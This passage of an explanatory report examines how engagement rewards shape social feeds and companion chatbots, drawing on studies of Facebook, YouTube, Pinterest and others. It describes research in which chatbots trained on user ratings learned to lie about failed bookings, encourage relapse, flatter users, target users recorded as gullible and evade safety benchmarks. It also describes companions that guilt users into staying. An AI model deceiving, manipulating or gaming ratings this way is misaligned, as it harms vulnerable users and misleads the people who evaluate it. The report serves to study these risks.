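| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

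All five tactics prolonged the chat. Participants rated their curiosity, anger, guilt and enjoyment just after the reply, and the researchers tested statistically which of these feelings accounted for the longer chats. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effect. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint. Anger helped explain the extra messages under every tactic but not the extra time, which suggests that people sent brief retorts.

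A follow-up with 1,160 people supports the finding about enjoyment. The hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed near 57. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that users had continued. In three-quarters of them, the user repeated that they wanted to leave. Many users were just being polite, and one asked, "Are you threatening me?" A reward like Chai's, which counts any further message as a success, would count that question as one.

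People said they would abandon a companion that grabbed their arm or pleaded with them (last column of the table). The hint prolonged chats the most but had no detectable effect on their intention to quit. A test that relies on return visits to expose manipulation might therefore remove the crude tactics and leave the most effective one in place.

These were stated intentions about an imaginary app, and the neutral reply was worded differently in the two experiments. The participants were paid to talk to a companion they had just met, and the largest effect was less than a minute and a half. The experiments show that a chatbot can increase engagement without increasing enjoyment, but they did not measure whether anyone was worse off afterwards.

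### Training on users who can be influenced

In the two-selves model, the platform doesn't change the user's tastes. But a chatbot can also earn a higher score by finding people who reward bad advice, or by changing what people do and how they feel about it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

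The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on the highest-rated conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated as bad ones, then repeated the process. The method needs only a good or bad label for each conversation, so it could also use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that companies collect.

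The experiments covered four kinds of conversation:

- **Emotional support.** Users described a temptation, such as drugs or violence, and gave high ratings to replies that supported it. The chatbot learned to encourage them. It told a chef recovering from heroin addiction that a small hit before an important night was a great idea.
- **Bookings.** The booking tool failed, but users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through.
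- **Politics.** The chatbot learned to agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme.
- **Advice on a risky step.** Users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as skipping medication after an organ transplant. In the simulation, those who did it had a good experience at first and then rated later replies more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead.

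In the advice setting, the chatbot changes the person who rates it, and its ratings rise because of what it has persuaded the user to do. Users in the emotional-support setting already wanted approval, so the chatbot only had to supply it.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When the researchers let the trained models reason in a private scratchpad, they found some signs of deliberate strategy. More often, the reasoning justified whatever the training had rewarded. A chatbot can therefore manipulate people without an explicit plan to.

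Not everyone rewards bad advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the emotional-support experiment with a population in which only 2% of users did. The chatbot had stored notes describing users' characters, for example as gullible. It learned to behave harmfully with the 2% and well with everyone else. In one comparison, two users used the same words to describe losing their temper at work and at home. The chatbot offered to help one of them explore the causes. It told the other, described in its notes as gullible, that his wife needed to be more submissive.

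Companions that remember earlier conversations also store clues about who is easily influenced, though the clues are rarely so explicit. In further tests where half the users were susceptible, the chatbot could pick up subtler cues from the messages themselves, though this was slightly harder in some settings.

Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking experiment, however, the chatbot stopped lying about the failed tool and began talking people out of booking, which is harder to notice.

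The harmful models also often scored about the same as the original on standard benchmarks, two for sycophancy and one for toxicity. The model that targeted only 2% of users scored no differently from the original. Adding safety data improved the scores but left most of the harm in emotional-support conversations. These results suggest that even a general sycophancy test, which OpenAI did not require before the GPT-4o update, could miss behaviour aimed at a small group.

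The study's main weakness is that the researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward bad advice. It shows what training can do when such users exist, but not how common they are. Williams and colleagues reply that a very small minority of such users would be enough, and the 2% result supports this.

The outcome also depends on the setting. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the four settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They made half of the simulated users susceptible, measured how much more harmfully each model treated these users than the others, and compared this gap with model size.

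| Setting | Correlation between model size and harmful targeting |
| --- | --- |
| Emotional support | −0.84 |
| Advice on a risky step | +0.81 |
| Politics | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer in emotional support but more harmful in the other two settings. Further tests linked this difference to details such as whether the instructions described the chatbot as a therapist and whether it had to infer that a user was susceptible. Most safety benchmarks did not predict which models would exploit people. The exception was a sycophancy benchmark in the advice setting, where models that scored as less sycophantic before training did less harm afterward.

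Eshuijs and colleagues also found that the models could earn high ratings without harmful replies, for example by using a warmer tone. Their training method compares a few replies to the same prompt and mostly reinforces what the model already tends to write. Williams and colleagues had picked the extremes from a much larger pool, where one rare harmful reply could have more influence. All 11 models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the trends with size may not hold for the models behind current companions.

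### Social reward hacking

*Social reward hacking* is an AI system's use of social cues to shape what a user wants or perceives, in a way that raises the system's short-term reward at the expense of the user's long-term psychological well-being. The reward might be longer conversations, more personal disclosures or better ratings. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term. Ordinary reward hacking needn't involve people, as in the standard example of a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more mess to clean up.

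Kirk and colleagues give flattery and emotional appeals against ending a relationship as examples of the social kind. Replika's chatbots, for instance, have urged users not to delete the app. Neither the company nor the user has to intend the result, and Kirk and colleagues think it may be most worrying when nobody does.

One proposed goal is *socioaffective alignment*, which means aligning an AI system with human goals while accounting for how the system and its user influence each other. Developers usually treat a user's goals as fixed before the conversation starts. In a long relationship, the conversations can change both what the user wants and how the user judges the replies, so the target changes during training.

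This makes the problem harder than in the two-selves model, where the reflective self's judgment is at least stable. Suppose a companion gradually persuades someone that their friends are tiresome. That person may later say sincerely that ten hours a week with the companion was time well spent, and a survey would record a success.

A change in what someone wants is not evidence of harm, though, because good friends and therapists also change people. Kirk and colleagues accept that legitimate change is hard to distinguish from undue influence. They set out three tensions for developers to consider, without offering a test that would settle them:

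- what the user wants now against what would benefit them later
- the companion's influence against the user's ability to make their own choices
- the comfort of an AI relationship against the need for human ones

Even a developer who had settled these questions would find it hard to train on well-being. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimized for well-being, describes this as a credit-assignment problem. If someone is less lonely after three months and 2,000 replies, it is very hard to tell which replies helped. Engagement can be measured at every turn, so training tends to rely on it instead. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) calls the resulting focus on immediate preferences "alignment myopia."

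Adorno, Moharir and Kandala simulated this problem on a small scale in *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment*, presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In their simulation, loneliness drifts over time, and repeated short-term comfort adds to a running total of harm. They trained some agents on engagement and others on long-term well-being. The engagement-trained agents learned to provide immediate relief without improving the underlying loneliness.

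Under the simulation's rules, rewarding engagement is enough to produce the bad policy. The simulation can't show that repeated comfort harms real people, because its designers wrote that harm into the rules. Simulations like this can still help researchers reject a faulty reward before anyone tries it on lonely people. To find out whether the rules are realistic, researchers have to study users, and Kirk and colleagues call for work on real interactions in natural settings.

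### Telling benefit from overuse

But people often keep talking to a companion because it helps them. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) describe the psychological consequences of these relationships as hotly contested. They cite accounts of better mood, less loneliness and fewer suicidal thoughts, along with concerns about excessive use and emotional dependence. For someone who is housebound or awake with a newborn at three in the morning, a long conversation may be the best thing available. It is also somewhat paternalistic for a developer to override adults' choices because it claims to know what they would want on reflection.

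This reply is right that heavy use is not evidence of harm, but it is not evidence of benefit either. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several measurements for content platforms that could help distinguish beneficial use from harmful use. The table adapts them to a companion chatbot.

| What to measure | If longer use helps | If people are overusing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction after conversations of different lengths | Keeps rising with length | Falls, perhaps after rising at first |
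| Time people wanted to spend against time they spent | The two are close | They spent much more than they wanted |
| Number of users as conversations get longer | Holds steady or grows | Falls, while those who remain stay longer |
| Response to a suggested break | Most people carry on | Many leave at once |

Each of these measures can mislead if taken alone. Lonelier people may talk for longer and report less satisfaction without one causing the other. Randomly assigning people to different versions of the chatbot would help separate the chatbot's effect from that of loneliness. Reducing regretted time to zero is not a sensible goal, because a person who never opens the app has none. The break test is the easiest to run, since OpenAI already shows reminders during long ChatGPT sessions and could randomly vary who gets them. If many people left as soon as a reminder appeared, that would suggest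 they had been continuing on impulse.

Social reward hacking could distort all four measurements, because the first two rely on users' judgment and the other two on their choices. Checking for it requires measuring outcomes outside the chat, such as loneliness or time spent with friends, in trials that follow randomly assigned users for weeks or months. Without random assignment, a finding that heavy users are lonelier could mean that the companion made them lonely or that lonely people turned to the companion.

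## Feeds that replaced clicks with watch time, conversation or return visits

Most platforms that moved away from clicks rewarded another behaviour instead, usually one that took more effort or came later. They had a commercial reason not to drop engagement ranking altogether. The semi-chronological feeds of 2020 reduced users' time on Facebook by 20% and on Instagram by 10%, and Fortune (2023) reported that those users spent more time on TikTok, YouTube and other sites.

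The losses seem to last. Cunningham and colleagues write that several platforms have kept some users on chronological feeds for months or years, and that these users continued to spend less time and return less often. Users Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Cunningham estimates that engagement ranking typically raises the number of daily users by 1% to 9% in the long run.

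Chronological feeds weren't clearly better for people either. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) found that people given chronological feeds in the 2020 experiments saw more political and untrustworthy content on both Facebook and Instagram, though less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not change significantly in three months.

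Those experiments only switched the ranking off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also switched it on for some users of X. According to Nature Asia (2026), users switched to the algorithmic feed engaged more and adopted more conservative policy priorities, while switching it off for others had little effect on their views. If companion chatbots work the same way, removing an engagement reward may not undo its effects on existing users. This is a guess, since X is a very different product.

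### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube recommended videos according to how many clicks they received. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared this to recommending a television show because many people had briefly flipped to it. A video with a misleading thumbnail could do very well. Suppose 10% of viewers click on a misleading video and watch for half a minute, while 4% click on an honest one and watch for eight minutes. The misleading video gets more clicks, but the honest one produces 0.32 minutes of viewing per person who sees the thumbnail, compared with 0.05 for the misleading one.

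YouTube therefore began to reward time watched. The company explained in *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012) that it was optimizing each video's contribution to the whole viewing session, including whatever the person watched next. Creators would gain nothing by shortening their videos to raise the percentage watched.

When YouTube's recommender switched from clicks to watch time, views immediately fell by 20%, wrote Cristos Goodrow, who had worked on it for over a decade, in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). Viewing time rose at once and kept rising, and YouTube later extended the change to search. Cunningham and colleagues cite Goodrow in saying that retention also rose in the long run, but his post contains no retention figure, so the public evidence for that gain is thin.

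The extra viewing is weak evidence of a benefit, because the new system was designed to increase it, but YouTube took it as a sign that people were happier with what they found. In an interview with WNYC Studios, Goodrow compared the new approach to a shop that learns after a sale how much the customer liked the camera. Watch time is closer to a measure of how much the customer used the camera. In 2021 he wrote that not all watch time is equal, and that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language.

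Chatbot companies have less to gain from this switch because a chatbot's reply has no thumbnail, and the user can read all of it before deciding whether to continue. Chai already rewarded replies that kept users writing, which is close to rewarding session length and has the same weakness that Goodrow later acknowledged in watch time.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In late 2017, Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less than they used to. The company responded with a measure called meaningful social interactions (MSI) and announced the change in January 2018. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), who ran the News Feed, wrote that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and rank those higher. Posts from friends and family would also take priority over public content. He told CNN that Facebook had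 been slightly overvaluing time spent and undervaluing interactions between people.

The team had little more than a month to choose the weights. According to internal documents described in Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (2021), it surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and estimated how many more original posts people wrote as a result. The weights therefore partly reflected what kept people posting, which may differ from what readers valued.

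| Interaction | Points in early 2018 |
| --- | --- |
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or a reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that depended on the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A comment could count as significant if it contained at least five different words, whatever they meant. An insult of five different words from a stranger could therefore earn 9 points, compared with 0.3 for a stranger's like.

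By Facebook's own measures, the change increased likes and comments, daily users, revenue and time spent looking at the feed during 2018. Facebook's first fall in daily users in the US and Canada came at the end of 2017, before the change, although Nieman Lab's *Is Facebook celebrating time better spent or time spent elsewhere* (2018) raised the possibility that the change had driven people away. The results varied by country. By April 2018 MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and Facebook later mixed in more video in 11 countries. In early 2019 its ranking team concluded that MSI no longer helped to increase visits.

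Meanwhile, employees were finding signs that the system rewarded anger. In November 2018, one employee found that links to BuzzFeed drew more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and then found the same pattern for 13 other publishers. The negative comments may not have caused the clicks, since a shocking story may attract both. The employee worried that publishers would notice the pattern and act on it.

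In April 2019, a Facebook researcher recorded complaints from several European political parties that they now had to post far more negative material to reach people. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. Parties have an interest in blaming the platform for their own tactics. But a change in ranking can alter what everyone posts, and an experiment on individual readers would miss that effect. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes the same limitation in the 2020 experiments.

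The weight on reaction emojis was a more direct problem. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* reports that Facebook valued them at five times a like because it assumed that people who used them felt more strongly about the post. One of the emojis was an angry face, and according to Nieman Lab (2021), platform integrity staff warned that this could amplify anger, and managers had a mixed record of responding. Facebook eventually cut the angry reaction to 1.5 times a like and then, in a change planned for October 2020, to zero. The team had also considered 0.5, and asked the communications department which value would be easier to defend in public.

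### What users said about the change

Cunningham and colleagues report that in a holdout experiment at Facebook, Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI) raised the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5%. If 200 people in every 1,000 would otherwise have given that rating, 201 would with MSI. In a 2019 analysis, MSI had at best barely significant effects on users' satisfaction with the feed, its relevance, and whether it showed people who mattered to them.

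Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people about their general well-being and found no difference from a group it had held back for six months. A survey that large can detect very small effects. If the two groups were the same size, the margin of error would be about 0.012 standard deviations either way (a standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another). So a meaningful average benefit to users is unlikely, though a small group could have gained or lost more.

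The comparison could also understate the harm, because people in the holdout group still read posts by friends, publishers and parties who were adapting to MSI. If those posts became angrier, both groups would have seen some of the anger.

A companion chatbot could have its own version of MSI, such as a reward for long or personal messages from the user. These take more effort than a thumbs-up and may show that the conversation matters to the person. But people also write at length when they are angry or distressed, so the chatbot might learn to keep a painful subject open, though this is an inference from Facebook's feed. Facebook was at least trying to promote contact between people, whereas the chatbot would be rewarded for contact with itself.

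### Return visits as a target

Cunningham compares ranking by engagement to selling apples by their looks alone, which would fill the shops with beautiful, bland apples. Whether people return to a platform also depends on how good they find the content after clicking. Someone who clicks on a misleading headline today may open the app less often next month. This is why platforms treat retention as the better target, and why, in Cunningham's view, their leaders would accept fewer daily users now if they were confident of having more later. Platforms also have to report active users to investors. Cunningham notes that most listed platforms publish this figure every quarter, and that he knows of none that publishes total engagement.

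Retention is much harder to put into a formula, because changing the weights barely affects it. Suppose half of all users open the app on a given day, and a new set of weights raises this to 50.05%. By a standard rule of thumb, a one-day comparison would need about 16 million people in each group to detect the difference reliably. Following people for longer reduces that number, but a platform with only five weights and three possible settings for each has 243 combinations to compare.

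Logs of ordinary use don't solve the problem, because people who comment a lot may return simply because they already like the app.

Platforms therefore look for early behaviours that predict later visits. For *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Xu, Chung and colleagues (2022) studied a Google platform with billions of users. They compared people who initially visited equally often and looked for behaviours that predicted who would be visiting more often five months later. Without matching people on initial frequency, the method would mostly have picked out the habits of those who were already keen. They then used the predictive behaviours as rewards in a recommender trained by reinforcement learning. In several live experiments, this improved long-term user experience, which they defined as people revisiting the platform.

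### Pinterest's test of revisits

Pinterest users save images and links, called Pins, to their own profiles. In *Save, Revisit, Retain*, Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) used a simple surrogate, training the ranking model to predict whether a user would save a Pin and then go back to it. A user counted as going back if they tapped on the saved Pin within about a week or scrolled past it on the same day. Pinterest added this prediction to the usual weighted sum. In offline tests, it worked best at 1.27 times the weight of an ordinary save. Pinterest then ran a live test for two months in 2025, with about 12 million users in each group.

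| Measure, per user | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Taps on saved Pins within a week | +1.18% |
| Total time on Pinterest | +0.39% |
| Active users | +0.10% |

The gain in active users is small but statistically significant, and it is worthwhile on a service with more than 500 million users. It shows that a delayed signal can be tied to one recommendation and used in ranking, but not that people were more satisfied. Jiang and colleagues treated a revisit as a sign of satisfaction and did not check this against any other measure. Very active users also supplied a disproportionate share of the revisits used to train the model.

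People often saved Pins about health, parenting and crafts but went back to them relatively rarely, whereas Pins about beauty and architecture drew more revisits. With the new ranking, saves rose most in topics such as beauty, architecture and entertainment, and fell in health and finance. Someone who saves an exercise for back pain may learn it and never need to look at it again, so that Pin counts for less under the revisit signal than a kitchen photo that people return to.

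### Fewer notifications on Instagram

Platforms can also bring people back by sending them notifications, and then a return visit says less about the product. Instagram used to choose recipients for a daily digest of stories by predicting who would click on it. Meta (2022) found that many of these notifications went to active users, who would often have seen the stories anyway. It replaced the prediction with an estimate of what the notification itself changes:

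uplift = P(active if sent) − P(active if not sent)

Suppose Ana would open Instagram with probability 0.95 if she got a notification and 0.94 if she didn't, while for Ben the figures are 0.30 and 0.20. Ana is more likely to click, but the notification raises Ben's probability of opening the app by ten times as much. To estimate this increase, called uplift, Meta randomly dropped half of the eligible notifications and trained a model on what users did next. It then sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement, though it gave no figures for either result.

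A companion app could use the same method to stop messaging people who would have come back anyway. But it might also target people who have decided to spend less time with the companion, since a message could change their behaviour a lot. Uplift measures how much the message changed their behaviour, but not whether they were glad of the change.

### Return visits to a companion chatbot

Return visits would probably be easier to optimize on a companion app than on Pinterest. Chai's reward models raised 30-day retention by 12% to 30%, over a hundred times Pinterest's gain in active users. The two measures differ, and Chai tested its models on new users of a weak chatbot, but detecting effects of that size takes far fewer people. A small company could plausibly choose its chatbot by measuring retention directly.

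On a feed, return visits help to separate clickbait from valuable content because users soon find clickbait disappointing. Users of a companion chatbot may enjoy the conversation as much as they expected, and so keep returning even if they lose sleep or neglect friends as a result. The Facebook employee who studied negative comments compared the company's content to fast food, which people also go back for.

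| | Keeps coming back | Stops coming back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better off | The conversations help | They helped, and the person no longer needs them |
| No better, or worse off | The person has become dependent | The conversations were disappointing |

A retention reward ranks everything in the middle column above everything in the right-hand one. That ranking is right when a helpful companion is compared with a disappointing one, but wrong when a companion that makes people dependent is compared with one that helps a lonely person make friends and then loses them as a user. A developer can't tell from visit counts alone which comparison they are making.

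### Completed goals and good endings

A developer could instead reward the chatbot when people do what they came to do. OpenAI has said it cares more about this than about time spent. The goal is fairly clear when someone wants to rehearse a difficult phone call. The app could ask about the goal at the start and, a few days later, ask whether the call took place. Like Pinterest's revisits, the answer would arrive late but could still be linked to a particular conversation. The chatbot could also game this measure by steering people towards easy goals or wording the follow-up question to invite a yes. And many people open a companion app simply for company, which has no obvious point of completion.

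How a conversation ends might be a more useful signal in those cases. A good ending could be one where the user says goodbye once, the chatbot lets them go, and they don't return a few minutes later in greater distress. Rewarding such endings would at least stop repeated goodbyes from counting as a success.

Two experiments give partial evidence about how a chatbot should end conversations, although neither trained one to do it well. De Freitas and colleagues found that people were less inclined to quit an app after a neutral reply to their goodbye than after a pleading one, so letting users leave doesn't necessarily make them less likely to return. But a reward for pleasant goodbyes could make a chatbot end conversations too early, as the reward for "love" reactions did, so a developer would have to check whether the user was ready to leave.

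## Surveys about single posts, and ratings of single replies

A company that measures watch time, comments and return visits has to guess what this behaviour means. It can also ask people, using an item-level survey about a single post. Cunningham and colleagues report that five of the seven platforms at the workshop on ranking signals said they already used such surveys.

### Turning a few answers into a score for every post

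In January 2026, Meta described its survey for Facebook Reels, a feed of short videos. Each day, in randomly chosen viewing sessions, Facebook asks one question, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5. A chatbot that also asked at random times would avoid one of the faults Meta found in thumbs-up clicks, which is that they cluster at the end of conversations.

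People can still ignore the question, so Meta weights the answers. The usual method is to estimate how likely each kind of user is to respond, then weight each answer by the inverse of that probability. Suppose 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 light users see the question. Forty heavy users answer, and 32 of them are satisfied. Ten light users answer, and four of them are satisfied. The raw result is 36 satisfied answers out of 50, or 72%. Light users were a quarter as likely to answer, so each of their answers counts four times, which lowers the result to 60%. The correction fails if the light users who answer differ from the rest in some way the company can't observe.

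Meta next reduces the answers to yes or no and trains a small model to predict them for any viewer and video. Many of the model's inputs are the ranking system's existing predictions of the viewer's behaviour, so the survey works partly by showing which kinds of engagement tend to go with satisfaction. On stored data, the model was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the rule of thumb it replaced. Meta then adds the model's prediction to the ranking formula as another term.

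These predictions are usually weak. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, though it could do better in certain cases. That means the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers, and a post predicted to score one standard deviation above average would get real answers only about 0.2 standard deviations above average. Such predictions can still improve a feed, because the small gains add up over an enormous number of posts. Training a chatbot on such a weak predictor would probably be riskier, because it leaves plenty of room for reward hacking.

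Answers are also scarce. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes EASQ, a system built at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. Kuaishou attached a questionnaire to about 0.5% of video views, and people clicked on fewer than 2% of the questionnaires, which leaves at most one answer per 10,000 views. At that rate, a companion app that sent a million replies a day would collect at most 100 ratings a day, and would need more than 300 years to match the 12 million labels behind one of Chai's reward models. An app can ask more often, as Chai did with its star ratings, but a pop-up during a conversation about a bereavement is more intrusive than one under a video.

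The questionnaire answers were so few that they would have had almost no influence if mixed with the click and watch-time data, so Li and colleagues gave the questionnaire its own small set of parameters, which the behavioural data can't change. They also added a training objective that pushes the main model to rank videos people called satisfying above those they did not.

### How the wording changes the answer

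Workshop participants had often found that people gave very different answers when asked whether a post made them angry and whether it would make people angry. Answers also differed between "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" On five-point scales, several participants found it hard to get anything but a 4 or a 5. "Worth your time" is a low bar, and in practice it doesn't separate posts that were somewhat worth it from those that were very much worth it. YouTube dealt with this by making most of its options superlatives, from "not good" through "good" and "very good" to "absolutely outstanding".

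This sensitivity gives the company much power over the result. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial decision to demote something.

In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta compared three survey wordings on the video feed of a large social media platform in 18 countries. They then checked how much one answer improved a prediction of whether the person would be back the next day.

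| What the survey asked about the video | Answers | Accuracy in predicting a return the next day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (behaviour and background only) | – | 78.0% |
| Whether it was worth the person's time | 76,263 | 78.0% |
| Whether it matched their interests | 58,872 | 78.2% |
| How likely they were to come back for more like it | 63,708 | 83.0% |

People's answers about whether a video was worth their time did not improve predictions of retention. The question may be too easy to say yes to, or what people value may differ from what brings them back the next day. Either way, a company that chooses its survey question by how well it predicts retention will probably end up measuring retention rather than what people value.

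### Tests on live feeds

In the most encouraging test, in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey to its ranking of political content. Views of misinformation fell by 12% over 15 days, according to internal documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The survey question doesn't mention accuracy, so the result suggests people often consider false political stories a waste of time. The test was too short to show how publishers would have adapted.

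The other tests were of the Reels survey, of the question about coming back, and of EASQ. Bakhshi and colleagues changed the ranking only where their model was fairly confident. If p is the predicted chance that the viewer would say they were likely to return, then:

final score = base score + α, if p > 0.76

final score = base score − β × (0.38 − p), if p < 0.38

Videos between the two thresholds kept their base score. The company tunes α and β. The demotion grows as the prediction gets worse, so a video at p = 0.18 loses twice as much as one at p = 0.28. Bakhshi and colleagues set the lower threshold so that about 60% of the demoted videos would have drawn a negative answer, and accepted that roughly two in five demotions would be mistakes.

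| Test | Length | Survey answers and complaints | Engagement | Retention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reels survey | Not stated | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% | +5.2% in total | Improved, no figure given |
| Retentive Relevance | 14 days | "Not interested" −2.6%, reported content −1.36% | Like rate +0.17% | Sessions per user +0.03% |
| EASQ, in two parts of the app | 7 days | "Satisfied" +0.9% and +0.5% | Watch time +0.56% and +0.46% | +0.04% in both |

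All three teams still treated retention as a test of success. Meta reports that every use of its survey model improved its top retention measure. Bakhshi and colleagues designed their question to predict return visits. Li and colleagues list retention first among their "user satisfaction metrics" and treat longer stays in the app as a sign of sustained value. The 2020 misinformation test is the exception, because its published result concerns what people saw.

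Some of the gains are close to circular. If a company trains a system to raise users' answers to a question and those answers rise, the training has worked, but users may not be better off. The falls in reports and "not interested" clicks are better evidence, since Bakhshi and colleagues did not train their model to predict those, although its inputs did include signs of negative feedback. Their gain in sessions per user has a margin of error of 0.026 points either way, so it only just differs from zero. They say that 14 days is too short to establish longer-run value to users.

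Survey results also depend on who is asked. Li and colleagues surveyed only people who had watched at least seven seconds or half of the video, which left out anyone who swiped away at once. Bakhshi and colleagues also asked about skipped videos. A chatbot company that requests ratings only after long conversations would leave out people who quit early, as Li and colleagues did, and would mostly learn what people who like long conversations think.

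### What Twitter users said they wanted

These tests added a survey term to a formula that engagement still dominated. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues examined what would happen if posts were ranked by survey answers alone. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the posts in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like it.

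Overall, people slightly preferred the engagement-ranked posts to the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated engagement-ranked political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than the newest political posts. Engagement ranking also selected posts that expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24).

The researchers then re-ranked each person's 20 or so posts by their answers, counting yes as 1, indifferent as 0 and no as −1, and kept the top ten. Posts in this simulated feed were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement feed. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing posts by people on the other side, so the answers partly reflected a wish to hear less from opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about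 the same.

That side effect may be smaller on a real platform. The pool held only about 20 posts, half of them picked for engagement, so it may have contained few civil posts from the other side. The survey allowed only three answers, so many posts tied, and Milli and colleagues had broken these ties at random. When they instead used information from outside the survey to break ties in favour of posts without hostility towards the other side, the feed became much less hostile and did not show people more of their own side.

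Feeds on X still don't match what users say they care about. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values expressed in the feeds of 715 US users with the values those users say they hold, and traced the mismatch to tensions within engagement.

### Advice that takes the user's side

People talk to companion chatbots about their quarrels without the other person there. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the chatbot takes the user's side. In the most realistic of their three experiments, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version had to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other as unreasonable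 and unjustified (the instructions appear in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint).

| After the live chat | Affirming chatbot compared with the disapproving one |
| --- | --- |
| Belief in having been right | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −10% |
| Rating of the replies' quality | +9% |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | +8% |
| Trust in its integrity | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% |

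A developer who measured only quality, trust and repeat use would choose the affirming chatbot on all three. Its quality rating was higher by about half a point on a seven-point scale. A rough calculation from the published margin of error suggests that a randomly chosen rating of the affirming chatbot would be higher than one of the other chatbot about 59% of the time. In the formula for reward models, this apparently mild preference corresponds to a score gap of about 0.36, and reinforcement learning would push towards the higher score in every conversation about a conflict.

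The comparison chatbot gave everyone disapproving replies, so the experiment can't show how flattery compares with balanced advice. Cheng and colleagues report that people often read neutral replies as agreement, which makes a fair baseline hard to build. Nobody had established who was at fault in the disputes discussed in the live chats, so some participants may have been right not to apologize.

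Cheng and colleagues' other two experiments, with 1,605 people, are stronger on that point. Participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from Reddit, where users had judged the person to be in the wrong. Reading an affirming reply still cut their willingness to make amends, by 28% in one experiment and 21% in the other. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming ones.

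The effect on people's judgment did not depend on whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, so making a companion less warm probably wouldn't help. Attributing the reply to a person rather than an AI also made no clear difference, even though people trusted the AI less.

The affirming chatbot behaved much like ordinary products of the time. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models in 2025, and on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of Reddit disputes where the community had sided against the poster. Those models are now old, and the figure may be different for current ones.

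### Why a rating in the moment goes wrong

Someone who rates a video has already got most of its value, but advice about a quarrel has its main effect later, when the user apologizes or doesn't. A rating at the end of the chat is therefore partly a forecast. The chatbot has just influenced the beliefs behind that forecast, and an affirming reply can get a high rating by changing the user's mind about who was right. A larger sample or a better correction for non-response would not remove this bias, because it affects users whether or not they answer.

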